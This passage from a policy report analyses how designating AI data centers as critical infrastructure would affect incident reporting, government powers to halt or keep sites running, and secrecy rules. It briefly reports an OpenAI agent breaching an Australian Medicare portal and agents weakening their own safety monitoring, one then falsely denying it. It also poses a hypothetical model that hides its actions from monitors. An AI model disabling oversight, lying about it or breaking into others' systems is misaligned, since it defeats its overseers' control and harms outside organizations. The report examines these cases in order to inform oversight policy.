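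| All 16 sectors, as proposed | A cyber incident with one of the four effects | 72 hours, to CISA |

User-minutes are the number of people affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes, so 30,000 customers losing service for half an hour would reach the threshold. Almost any interruption to a popular AI service would pass it. But the rule covers only communications providers, so an AI company doesn't have to report a chatbot outage.

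Under the electricity and telephone rules, reporting depends mostly on how much service people lost, so a storm or a software error can trigger a report as easily as a hacker can. Amazon would have had to report its 2025 outage under rules like these. Utilities must also report a cyberattack that could have affected the reliability of the grid, even if no one lost power.

The chemical rule comes closest to what safety oversight of AI would need, because it is triggered by harm to people or property. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, requires reports of fatal leaks whether or not anyone attacked the plant. An equivalent AI rule might require a developer to report when its model contributed to a death or a costly crime. Developers would find this harder than plant managers, who can usually see that a tank has leaked, because a developer may never learn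 what a customer did with a model's answer.

Another reporting duty would also add work for companies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that one cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. A federal council counted more than 50 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. CISA's proposal would excuse a company from reporting if it had already sent another agency substantially similar information within a similar time, but only if CISA and that agency had signed an agreement.

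### Four events

The examples below show what officials would hear about under the proposed definitions. They assume that the events involve OpenAI and the data center at Abilene, where Oracle runs the computers that OpenAI uses, and that the rule has taken effect as CISA proposed it.

| Event | Would it count? | Who would report? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone strike cuts service | Probably | Oracle, OpenAI and any covered customer whose own business stopped |
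| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | OpenAI, and Oracle if the thief also broke into its systems |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into another organization's system | Yes, if the damage is substantial | The organization it broke into |
| An OpenAI agent weakens the company's own monitoring | Probably not | Probably nobody |

A drone strike on a data center could meet CISA's proposed definition of a cyber incident, which doesn't require an attacker to use a computer. A drone that destroys servers makes the information on them unavailable, and its operator has no lawful authority to do so. But CISA's examples all involve computer attacks, and its reporting form has questions about things like malware and social engineering. A lawyer could also argue that Congress was thinking about hackers. CISA's final rule may settle the point.

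If the strike counted, each covered company would report the effect on its own business. CISA's proposal gives the example of a hospital that can't operate because of a ransomware attack on its medical records software vendor. The hospital would have to report, and the vendor might too. Similarly, Oracle would report the damage at Abilene, and OpenAI would report that it could not serve its customers. Officials would already know about the drone strike, but the reports would help them understand how far the disruption had spread.

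CIRCIA handles the theft of model weights better than any other AI incident. Whether a theft is substantial depends partly on how sensitive the data is, and a frontier model's weights are among the most sensitive files a company can own. A theft by an employee would count the same as one by a foreign hacker. If the thief got in through a weakness in Oracle's cloud, OpenAI would have to report the theft under the fourth effect, which has no minimum level of damage.

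Oracle would have to report separately only if it suffered a substantial incident itself. If the thief used an OpenAI engineer's login and never touched Oracle's own systems, Oracle would have nothing to report. The American approach works better here than the British and European data center rules, under which the only company that knew about such a theft might have no duty to report it.

A company may stop sending updates once an incident has been "fully mitigated and resolved", but after a theft of model weights it cannot be sure of having recovered every copy. If OpenAI discovered somebody running its stolen model years later, it might still owe CISA an update.

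The ransom rule would be less useful. CISA reads the Act as defining a ransomware attack as one that disrupts a company's systems or threatens to, so demanding money not to publish stolen data doesn't qualify. OpenAI could pay a thief to keep the weights private without triggering the 24-hour deadline, although it would still have to report the theft.

A report on a stolen model would tell officials how the thief got in. But the main items CISA lists concern networks, weaknesses and defenses, so officials might learn little about what the model could help somebody do, which is the most urgent question for public safety.

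**The break-in by an AI agent.** In a similar incident in June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

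CIRCIA would not cover an Australian government portal. If the agent had broken into the computers that run Medicare in the United States, the federal agency responsible would have had to report to CISA under a separate law already in force. If the victim had been an American hospital with at least 100 beds, it would have had to report a substantial breach under the proposed rule. A small clinic might not have had to report to CISA, although health privacy rules could still have required it to notify patients.

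Owning the agent would not by itself have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents. CISA wrote that the duty falls "solely on the covered entity that the incident impacts". CISA was discussing suppliers whose products give hackers a way into their customers' systems, but its wording also excludes a developer whose agent attacks an unrelated organization. OpenAI would have to report only if the incident also did substantial damage to its own systems or business, for example by forcing it to shut down a major service.

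This leaves the duty to report with the party that may know least. The 72-hour deadline starts running when the victim reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so a hospital that never noticed the agent would have no deadline. The developer might have a complete log of what its agent did but no duty under CIRCIA to tell CISA or the hospital. CISA's power to demand information wouldn't help much, because it is aimed at covered companies that fail to report their own incidents.

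The arrangement makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, since no government can expect criminals to file reports. But an AI developer is a known company with lawyers, records and a reason to stay on good terms with regulators, so requiring it to report what its agents do to others would be practical.

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

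This may be the most important of the four events for safety oversight. Developers use monitoring to find out when a model is misbehaving, and an agent that weakens it and then lies could hide something worse. But the event fits CIRCIA badly, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and were following its instructions as they understood them, and no outsider broke in. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that nobody had acted "without lawful authority".

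The Act also excludes incidents that an "entity" causes in good faith while doing what a system's owner asked. CISA's example is a contractor who accidentally misconfigures a device and causes an outage. The exclusion would probably also cover a contractor who misunderstood an instruction and switched off the monitoring. Congress wrote the exclusion before companies gave AI agents this much freedom, and it might not cover an agent that did the same, because CISA reads "entity" elsewhere in the Act to mean a person or organization and specifically excludes software.

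CISA's examples give some support for requiring a report. CISA says that an employee who gains unauthorized administrative access could cause a reportable incident, and an AI agent that exceeds its permissions seems similar. CISA also says that a cyber incident at a chemical plant would probably count if it noticeably raised the chance of a toxic release, even if nothing leaked. By analogy, weakening the monitoring of a dangerous model could have a serious impact on the safety of a developer's operations.

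But the comparison with the chemical plant helps only if the event is a cyber incident. CISA lets companies use "reasonable judgment" to decide whether they have had a substantial one, so a developer that wanted to stay silent would have a good legal argument. OpenAI published its two cases anyway. It could also have reported them to CISA voluntarily, which the agency encourages.

Other industries' rules probably wouldn't cover the event, because it caused no power failure, telephone outage or chemical release. Grid auditors would have no reason to notice it. Some AI laws require safety incidents to be reported, regardless of critical infrastructure status.

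CISA could not do much about this gap in its final rule. Congress wrote the requirements for unlawful action and actual harm into the Act, and CISA has acknowledged that it can raise Congress's threshold for a substantial incident but not lower it. Making AI data centers a sector would not change those definitions. Officials would hear about every agent that disables its monitors only if Congress required a company to report what its own models do, even when nobody has attacked the company and nobody has yet been hurt.

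## Who could order an AI data center to stop, or to keep running?

Even if officials learned in time that an AI model was dangerous, they could halt it only if they had legal authority to order someone to stop. American law gives officials several powers to shut down a site and several to keep one running. Congress wrote them with power plants, telephone networks and factories in mind, so some apply to AI data centers better than others.

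| Power | Effect | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Keep running | War, or an electricity emergency such as a sudden shortage | Energy secretary | Usually up to 90 days, renewable | Rehearing by the department, then a federal appeals court |
| Grid security emergency order | Either | An attack or solar storm that threatens the grid, once the president declares an emergency | Energy secretary | 15 days, renewable if the president agrees | Rehearing, then a federal appeals court |
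| Communications Act, section 706 | Either | For wired networks, war or the threat of war | President | Six months after the threat ends | Owners can sue for more compensation |
| Defense Production Act | Mostly keep running | A national defense need | President, or an agency the president picks | As long as Congress renews the act | An ordinary lawsuit |
| Chemical security order (lapsed in 2023) | Stop | A security violation, or an imminent threat to life | Homeland security secretary | Until the danger or violation ends | Appeal within the department |
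| Clean Air Act emergency order | Stop | Pollution that endangers people's health | Environmental Protection Agency | 60 days, unless the agency goes to court | A federal court |
| Nuclear safety order | Stop | A threat to public safety, or a broken license condition | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Until the commission lifts it | A hearing, then a federal appeals court |

### Keeping a coal plant open

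The Trump administration has used section 202(c) heavily. In May 2025, the Department of Energy ordered Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to keep its J.H. Campbell coal plant open about a week before the plant was due to close. Neither the utility nor the regional grid operator had asked for help. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) reports that the department had never before issued such an order on its own initiative. Consumers Energy had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices.

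Earlier orders mostly dealt with storms, heat waves and equipment failures, and lasted from a few hours to just under 90 days. The longest case that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* identifies ran from June 2017 to March 2019, through repeated renewals, while a utility in Virginia built a transmission line. The department's rules, which date from 1981, define an emergency as an unexpected shortage and leave long-term problems to the utilities.

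Three states and several environmental groups challenged the Campbell order, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard described section 202(c) as "a narrow, last-resort backstop" (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The court also objected that the department's idea of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

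The department defends its orders by pointing to the storms of early 2026, when Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day for almost two weeks. A spokesperson said the orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. The plant was clearly useful that month, but its output doesn't show whether the region would have run short without it. According to Klass and Owen, the grid operator said after the first order that it had enough supply for the next year.

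The ruling took almost 16 months, during which the department renewed its order about every 90 days. It did not answer requests to reconsider the second order until January 2026, about two months after that order expired. On November 13 it issued a seventh order, despite having lost in court. Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*, reported that Consumers Energy had by then spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has let the utility spread its costs across a grid region covering 11 states and a Canadian province, a decision Michigan's attorney general is contesting. In December, the appeals court rejected the department's bid to overturn the ruling, according to Howland (2026) in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*.

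An official who can issue short orders and renew them can get most of what the government wants before a court decides whether the first order was legal. This would also be true of stop orders. A developer that was certain to win in court might still lose a year of work, which is a good reason for any power to stop AI work to come with a fast appeal.

Section 202(c) already benefits AI data centers. President Trump cited growing demand from AI and data centers when he declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, so their need for electricity is part of the administration's case for keeping old plants open. Using the section to restrict a data center's computing would be much harder, because the section covers the generation, delivery and transmission of electricity and does not mention what customers do with it.

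### Borrowing the data centers' generators

In January 2026, the department began issuing orders that directly covered data centers. As a winter storm approached, grid operators asked for permission to make data centers run their backup generators, which usually burn diesel.

The Energy Department's order for PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, ran from January 26 through January 31. It let PJM direct data centers and other big customers to run their generators as a last resort before cutting off homes and businesses. PJM had to tell the department within a day if it did so. Texas's grid operator and the utility Duke Energy received similar orders, and the department used the same authority again for PJM in May and for a grid operator in the central states in July.

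The orders don't shut down any computers, because a data center that starts its generators can keep working while drawing less power from the grid. This leaves more power for its neighbors, but they may have to breathe the exhaust. If a company breaks a pollution rule because it is complying with a section 202(c) order, the law doesn't treat that as a violation. The Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026) confirmed that hours run under the storm orders don't count toward a generator's annual limits.

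The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* exempted generators that serve a "critical reliability or backup need". It listed defense and homeland security sites, hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants, gas pipelines and "other similar facilities". The list did not include data centers, which the secretary had aimed the order at. If AI data centers were officially designated critical infrastructure, their owners could argue more strongly that they were similar facilities and should keep their generators for themselves.

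### Orders during an attack on the grid

Congress created a second emergency power over electricity in 2015 (16 U.S.C. § 824o-1). It applies when a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm threatens equipment that the grid depends on. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order whatever emergency measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid.

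These orders could apply to a data center. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of emergency orders* lists "any owner, user, or operator of critical electric infrastructure" among the possible recipients. A gigawatt data center connected to high-voltage lines is plausibly a user. If hackers took control of its machines and made its power demand swing violently, the secretary could probably order the site to disconnect.

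The power might even reach a model if the model itself were attacking the grid. Suppose an OpenAI agent running at Oracle's Abilene site in Texas attacked the control systems of power companies. Once the president had declared an emergency, the secretary could argue that shutting the agent down was necessary to protect the grid. Like Australia's power to intervene during a cyber incident, the order could deal only with the attack under way. The secretary would have no power over a model that was helping someone make a pathogen, because it would pose no threat to the grid.

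The same section lets the energy secretary designate places as critical to national defense if they depend on outside electricity. The secretary can then issue emergency orders to protect the equipment that supplies them. In a May 2025 executive order on nuclear power for national security, Trump told the Energy Department to begin designating AI data centers located at, or run in coordination with, its own facilities. This designation has legal consequences, but they are extra help in keeping the data centers supplied with power.

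### Wartime powers over networks and factories

Under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, once the president proclaims that the country is at war or under threat of war, the president can close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment or hand the facility to a government department. Congress extended the section to wired networks in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The government must pay the owners fair compensation. An owner who thinks the offer is too low can take three-quarters of it and sue for more.

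An AI data center may or may not count as a facility for wire communication. The Act's definition includes equipment and services "incidental" to sending messages by wire, so a site that runs a chatbot for internet users might qualify. A site used only to train a model is much less connected to anyone's messages. A president who proclaimed a threat of war to stop a training run would also have to defend the proclamation, politically if not in court.

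In peacetime, the Federal Communications Commission controls telephone companies through permission to operate. In October 2021, it withdrew that permission from the American arm of China Telecom on national security grounds and gave the company 60 days to stop its domestic and international service. Telephone companies also need the commission's approval before they abandon service to a community, so the commission can keep a company running by refusing. An AI data center needs no federal license to operate, so officials cannot shut one down by withdrawing permission.

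For national defense, the president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to allocate materials, services and facilities, and to make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. Willfully disobeying can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. These powers, like most of the act, expire unless Congress renews them, which it does for a limited period at a time.

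Critical infrastructure status matters under the Defense Production Act because Congress defined "national defense" in the act to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. In April 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading through slaughterhouses and some had closed, President Trump invoked the act to keep meat plants open, writing that the closures were undermining critical infrastructure. Workers and unions objected that the plants were not safe. Critical infrastructure status can therefore be used as an argument against people who want a dangerous workplace to pause.

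In February 2026, the Pentagon also threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safety restrictions on how the military could use its models. The threat concerned a model, not a data center's status. But if the law already treated a developer's systems as critical infrastructure, the government could more easily describe the developer's refusal as a danger to national defense.

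### Stopping a plant because it is dangerous

Under the old chemical security program, the Department of Homeland Security could order a plant to cease operations if it kept violating its security duties. The secretary could also order a plant to reduce or stop its work without a hearing if violations or the risk of a terrorist attack put lives in imminent danger. The department had to consult the company first where practicable. These powers lapsed with the rest of the program.

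The Environmental Protection Agency can still stop a site that is harming its neighbors. In May 2021, it ordered the Limetree Bay refinery in the U.S. Virgin Islands to halt operations for up to 60 days after accidents sprayed oil onto nearby homes. The owners announced in June that they would close the refinery indefinitely and filed for bankruptcy in July. The agency could use the same power on a data center whose gas turbines were poisoning the air, but the order would be based on the exhaust, regardless of what the computers were doing.

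Nuclear regulators have shut down a plant because they no longer trusted the people running it. Although nothing had leaked, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The first reactor did not restart until 1989, after the company had replaced managers and retrained its staff.

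The Peach Bottom order is the closest American precedent for the kind of order that safety oversight of AI might need. An official might reasonably want an AI developer to stop work until its management listened to its safety team, even if its model had harmed nobody. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could issue the Peach Bottom order because it licensed the plant and had inspectors who knew what good operation looked like. It did not rely on the plant's importance to the power supply, which was, if anything, a reason to keep the plant running.

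### Who loses power first in Texas

A utility can stop a data center by cutting off its power, for reasons unrelated to AI. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, covers users that need at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect to the grid after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the state's grid operator orders forced outages. When an emergency is near, the grid operator can also tell large sites with substantial backup generation to switch to it or use less electricity.

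The Texas law allows a disconnection order only during an electricity shortage, and the order lapses when supply recovers. Officials could not use the law to stop a dangerous model when there is enough power. The disconnection rule may also not cover parts of the Abilene site that were connected by the end of 2025.

The law exempts certain industrial customers and natural gas facilities that have critical status, for reasons that go back to the February 2021 blackout. During a severe winter storm, so many Texas power plants failed that the grid operator ordered utilities to cut about 20,000 megawatts of demand, the largest forced outage in American history. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and over 200 people died.

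Texas relies heavily on gas-fired power plants, and many of the wells, pumps and processing sites that supply them run on electricity. Texas utilities kept lists of customers to spare in an emergency, but most of the gas sites that federal investigators surveyed had never been registered as critical. During the February 2021 blackouts, utilities therefore cut power to sites that were supplying fuel to power plants. Those plants then generated less electricity, which made the shortage worse. Frozen equipment did more damage than the missing registrations, but registering the sites would have cost almost nothing. Later that year, the Texas legislature told regulators to identify critical gas facilities in advance.

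When a utility lists a site as critical, other customers therefore lose power before it does. That made sense for the gas sites because protecting them would have kept the power on for other people. The case for a data center is stronger if it serves hospitals than if it is training a new model, since the developer could save the training run and resume it a few days later.

In a shortage like the one in 2021, sparing a one-gigawatt training site from power cuts could also leave hundreds of thousands of households without power in the cold. According to the Energy Department, the Campbell plant's 650 megawatts could supply that many homes.

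A federal sector label would not put a data center on a Texas utility's list of critical customers, because the state decides who qualifies. But data center owners could cite the label when asking for an exemption, as some businesses cited CISA's guidelines on critical workers in 2020. Other states that are writing rules for large electricity users could adopt the label in those rules.

### Halting a training run at a one-gigawatt site

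Suppose an AI developer rents a one-gigawatt data center from another company to train a model. Partway through training, the developer's tests show that the model has learned to hide what it is doing from its monitors. Some of the developer's staff want to stop the run, but managers want to finish it. A federal official hears about the test results and wants the run halted until outside experts have examined the model.

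The electricity powers don't fit this case, because there is no shortage and nobody is attacking the grid. After the Campbell ruling, a court probably wouldn't accept a loose definition of an emergency under section 202(c). Section 706 would require the president to proclaim a threat of war and to treat a training site as part of a communications network. The authority to issue chemical security orders has lapsed, and it never covered computers. The site also has no operating license like the one held by the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

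The Defense Production Act probably comes closest to letting the president stop a training run. The president could order the owner to give the site's chips to defense work, which would displace the run. But the act is meant to get things made, so using it to block production would invite a lawsuit, and the president would need to explain why the defense work needed those particular chips. Before using the act to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. That finding might be easy to make about AI chips now, but it has nothing to do with whether the model is safe.

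So the official has no power that clearly fits. Officials could ask the developer to pause, threaten its government contracts or make the dispute public. These methods might well work on a company that cares about its reputation, but they all depend on the developer giving in. Some lawmakers have proposed giving the government direct power to block a model.

If the official did have such a power, the cost of using it would depend heavily on how broadly the official wrote the order. If the building and its chips cost $40 billion and lasted five years, leaving them idle would waste about $22 million a day, or $1.3 billion over 60 days. By comparison, keeping Campbell open has cost Consumers Energy a little over half a million dollars a day. At a site like Colossus 2, where three companies share the machines, a full shutdown could also cut off customers with no connection to the dangerous model.

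An order that covered only the training run would be far cheaper than one that covered the whole data center. The owner could put the chips to other work within days and would probably find customers quickly, given the demand for AI computing. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so they can recover from hardware failures. If the experts found nothing wrong, the developer could resume from the last copy, having lost mostly time. The official should still let the machines wind down gradually, because a sudden one-gigawatt drop in demand could disturb the grid, as a sudden drop from data centers in Northern Virginia did in 2024.

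Those saved copies also limit what closing a building can achieve. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the developer could send it to another site in under half an hour. If the order named only the building's owner, the developer could load the latest copy into a rented cluster in another state and continue training. It would need a lot of chips to train at the same speed, but far fewer to start serving the model to customers.

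Closing a refinery stops it from spraying oil because the hazard is on site, but the hazard in this example is a file that can be copied and stored elsewhere. An effective order would have to go to the developer and cover every copy the developer controls, wherever it is stored. Officials would mostly have to rely on the developer's records to find those copies. Even then, the order could not recall a copy that someone had already stolen or that the developer had published for anyone to download.

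## What information would become secret?

Local residents, journalists and outside researchers also watch data centers, and they depend on what companies and governments let them see. Critical infrastructure law often restricts that access. Since 2001, Congress and federal agencies have offered infrastructure companies confidentiality, partly to keep useful details from attackers and partly to persuade companies to tell the government more.

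A sector label would not make any document secret by itself. Most of the protections apply to particular documents. Oracle could already request protection for a document by arguing that the Abilene data center meets the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, and a label would make that argument more likely to succeed.

### Three kinds of protected information

Under the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies usually have to release their records to anyone who asks, but Congress has exempted three kinds of critical infrastructure information.

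| Kind of information | Who may see it | Penalty for disclosing it | Use in lawsuits and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security information that a company volunteers to CISA | Officials and contractors working on security, Congress and federal auditors | For federal employees, dismissal and up to a year in prison | Prosecutors can use it, but civil litigants and most regulators need the company's consent |
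| Details of the electric grid | Officials, and outsiders who show a need and sign an agreement | For FERC staff, possible dismissal or prosecution | Parties to a FERC case can get it under a protective agreement |
| Chemical security information (program lapsed in 2023) | People with a "need to know" | Civil penalties for anyone who should have known its status | Closed to unrelated lawsuits unless the homeland security secretary allowed it |

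The first kind is called Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. The company adds a statement to the document asking for protection and certifies that the information isn't normally public. Protection starts when CISA receives the document and does not expire. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2026), CISA can remove the protection only if the company asks or if the information was already public when the company sent it.

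Under the U.S. Code (2024), nobody may use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Agencies can't use it for "collateral regulatory purposes" either, unless both the company and CISA agree. If OpenAI volunteered a report on a flaw in its defenses and CISA passed it to another agency, that agency could help fix the flaw but could not fine OpenAI based on the report.

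A company can't hide a fact from everyone by sending it to CISA, because the statute lets people use information they lawfully get in other ways. Volunteering information also doesn't satisfy a separate legal duty to report it. But CISA's rules extend the ban on use in civil lawsuits to copies the company keeps, so its lawyers could try to keep those copies out of court.

An open-government group asked Santa Clara County, California, for its digital base map, and the county obtained federal protection for the map while resisting the request. In 2009, a state appeals court ruled that the federal law behind that protection restricts those who receive protected information from the government, and does not excuse whoever submitted it from disclosing it. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but it is a sensible reading of the statute.

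Secrecy is more limited for grid information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) includes in its energy category engineering, vulnerability or design details that would help someone plan an attack, but excludes a site's general location. The U.S. Code limits each designation to five years unless officials renew it, and lets a judge examine the documents privately to decide whether they should be protected. Landowners near a project can get detailed route maps without signing a nondisclosure agreement.

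The rule can still favor secrecy in practice. FERC withholds a document from the public as soon as a company labels it protected, before anyone checks the claim. Even after the designation's five-year term ends, the document stays secret until an official removes the designation.

FERC has acknowledged that a large part of the information it now protects was public before September 11, 2001. After the attacks, it removed from its public files documents likely to contain detailed specifications, and in 2003 it created a process for requesting them (FERC, 2020).

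FERC and NERC have also argued over whether to name utilities that break security standards. In 2019 their staff proposed publishing the names. Utilities objected that this would show hackers where to look, and in 2020 the staff reversed their position. Utility Dive reported that the staff also recommended ending the publication of redacted violation notices. A customer of an American utility therefore can't readily find out whether it has broken the rules on protecting its control rooms.

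The chemical program went furthest, protecting security plans, inspection records and any similar information the secretary chose to add. The Congressional Research Service (2007) described the result as a status between sensitive and classified information. In enforcement proceedings, the U.S. Code (2023) required officials to treat the material as if it were classified.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) also applied to anyone who received the information and should reasonably have recognized it as protected. On a literal reading, a journalist with a leaked inspection report could have faced a civil penalty and an order to return the report. Courts might have rejected such a penalty under the First Amendment, but the threat could discourage a small newspaper from publishing.

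### Reports that regulators can't act on

Cyber incident reports under CIRCIA will have their own protections once CISA's rule takes effect. The U.S. Code bars federal, state and local governments from using information they got "solely" from a company's report to CISA to regulate or punish that company. This limit does not apply to an agency that expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA.

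The word "solely" lets regulators act on evidence they get from other sources. If OpenAI reported a theft of model weights, a state attorney general who learned of it only through CISA could not use the report to bring a case. If a former employee had also told the attorney general about the theft, the attorney general could bring a case on that evidence.

Nobody can sue a company for submitting a required report, and litigants can't use the report, or drafts written only to prepare it, as evidence. They can still demand the computer logs that show what happened. A company that stays silent until CISA issues a subpoena has less protection, because CISA may pass what it obtains to prosecutors or regulators.

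A separate 2015 law covers the threat data that companies share every day, such as the internet addresses hackers use, and limits what governments may do with it. The law was due to expire in December 2026. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups urged Congress to renew it for ten years.

### How telephone outages became confidential

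Starting in 1992, American telephone companies had to report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and anyone could read the reports. Richard Kuhn, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied two years of them and found that human error caused about half the outages. Customers and reporters could also see which companies had outages.

In 2004 the FCC proposed requiring wireless, cable and satellite companies to report outages, as wireline companies already did. The Department of Homeland Security supported more reporting but warned that public reports could show terrorists where networks were weak. That August the FCC adopted the requirement and made all outage reports confidential, including those from the wireline companies, which had been filing publicly for 12 years.

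Officials received much more information than before, but the public lost access to what it used to see. State regulators also lacked direct access to the database. California asked for it in 2009, but the FCC did not agree to give it to states until 2021, and then only if they kept the reports confidential.

The FCC can still publish its own findings about a serious failure. After AT&T's wireless network went down for at least 12 hours in February 2024, the commission released a detailed report that named the company and traced the outage to a faulty network change. Such reports are a reasonable compromise for the biggest failures, but the FCC chooses which ones to explain.

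### The chemical accident data

The fight over chemical plants' worst-case data began with a 1990 law meant to inform people living nearby. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to collect risk plans from the plants and make them public. The agency planned to put the plans, including the worst-case estimates, online when they arrived in 1999.

The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database would help terrorists choose targets. The Environmental Protection Agency agreed to keep the worst-case estimates off its website, but others could still request the data and post it themselves. In August 1999, Congress blocked such requests for a year while officials studied the danger. The Justice Department concluded in 2000 that posting the data would raise the risk of an attack.

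The compromise, issued in August 2000, is still the basic arrangement. People can read the worst-case estimates on paper in federal reading rooms. They may take notes but not make copies, and can generally look up no more than ten plants a month. That is enough for a resident worried about one plant, but it makes a national comparison very slow.

After the 2001 attacks, the agency took the rest of the plans off its website, but advocacy groups obtained them through records requests and posted them. In 2024 the agency launched an online tool that let people look up plants near their homes but left out the worst-case estimates. Industry groups asked the Trump administration to remove the tool, and it went offline in April 2025.

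Secrecy can keep safety information from people in danger, as it did after Hurricane Harvey in August 2017. Floodwater cut the power to refrigerators at the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. The chemicals inside warmed up and caught fire, and officials evacuated everyone within a mile and a half. Arkema cited security in refusing to publish a full inventory of what was on the site, while residents were trying to learn what they might be breathing.

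The best evidence that outsiders can use such data well comes from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In 2006 it surveyed plants that had left the risk program and found 284 that had switched to safer chemicals or processes, reducing the danger to 38 million people. Publicity may not have caused the switches, but the filings let outsiders find the plants and learn that many of the changes had been cheap.

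### Maps and meetings

On August 26, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security closed HIFLD Open, a public website with hundreds of maps of American infrastructure, including hospitals, power lines and cell towers. Approved government users kept access to a secure version. Much of the data remained available from the agencies that produced it, and volunteers copied the site before it closed. But researchers lost the one place where they could easily see, for example, which high-voltage lines ran past a proposed data center.

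The public can't attend ANCHOR-CI's council meetings, and the councils are exempt from announcing them or publishing their papers. The homeland security secretary justified the exemption by citing "the sensitive nature of the subject matter", according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

Companies need privacy to discuss an unrepaired weakness, but they need it much less when advising officials on policy. The councils will do both. If a data center council recommended weaker inspections, the department could publish that advice without helping hackers, but the exemption lets it keep the advice secret.

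### Does secrecy deliver what it promises?

The security argument for secrecy is strong for specific weaknesses, such as a list of broken alarms at Abilene, which would help a thief but be of little use to most residents. The argument is weaker for general information. In 2004, researchers at the think tank RAND examined 629 public federal map datasets and judged that fewer than 6 percent could be useful to an attacker. They considered none of them critical, often because an attacker could get similar information elsewhere or by looking at the site.

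The other argument is that companies share more when they trust the government to keep the information confidential. The Department of Homeland Security made this argument in 2004 when it set up the program for volunteered information, noting that companies had for years blamed their reluctance to share on fear of disclosure. But GAO found that the program received fewer than 300 submissions in roughly its first two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information* (2006) found that some owners hesitated to share despite the legal protections. Companies may have feared regulators and bad publicity as much as leaks, or seen little benefit in sharing.

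In 2002, Congress chose a broader exemption over a more limited Senate proposal. Public interest groups had warned that barring the information from civil suits could shield companies from liability under environmental, labor and consumer law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*, infrastructure owners preferred the broader version but regarded the Senate proposal as a workable compromise.

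Secrecy also matters less for getting companies to report when the law requires them to. Telephone companies filed public outage reports for 12 years because they had to. They may write more candidly now that the reports are confidential, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

### What outsiders could lose sight of

Designation would do little to hide how much power an AI data center uses, because Epoch AI and others could still estimate it from open sources. The Clean Air Act makes emissions data public, so residents could probably still learn how many diesel generators a site had. Wiring diagrams and cooling layouts would be easier to withhold because they could help an attacker.

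Local governments already withhold information about data centers from residents. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data centers built or proposed had signed nondisclosure agreements. In Oregon, the city of The Dalles sued to keep The Oregonian newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. After the city gave up in 2022, residents learned that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. If data centers were designated critical infrastructure, a city could also cite security as a reason to withhold such information.

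Exact chip counts are mostly confidential now, apart from what companies choose to announce. Inspectors could learn the true number, but under rules like those for chemical plants, it would go into a protected inspection file. Lawmakers who wanted the public to know the size of the largest training sites would have to require publication.

Information about security failures would probably be the biggest loss. A developer's reports to CISA, the results of break-in tests and the names of companies that broke security rules could all be confidential under rules like those for existing critical infrastructure. Investors would still see what companies file with securities regulators, because the protection for volunteered information doesn't cover those filings. Even so, a hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might have no way to learn that one had been hacked repeatedly.

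Test results are harder to classify. The law's definition of critical infrastructure information includes "security testing", so a test of whether hackers could steal or corrupt a model would fit. A test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen fits less well, since it concerns what the model could do to others. But the definition also includes misuse of communications systems that "threatens public health or safety", and a developer could argue that this covers a dangerous chatbot. The argument would be stronger if the government designated models as well as buildings, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

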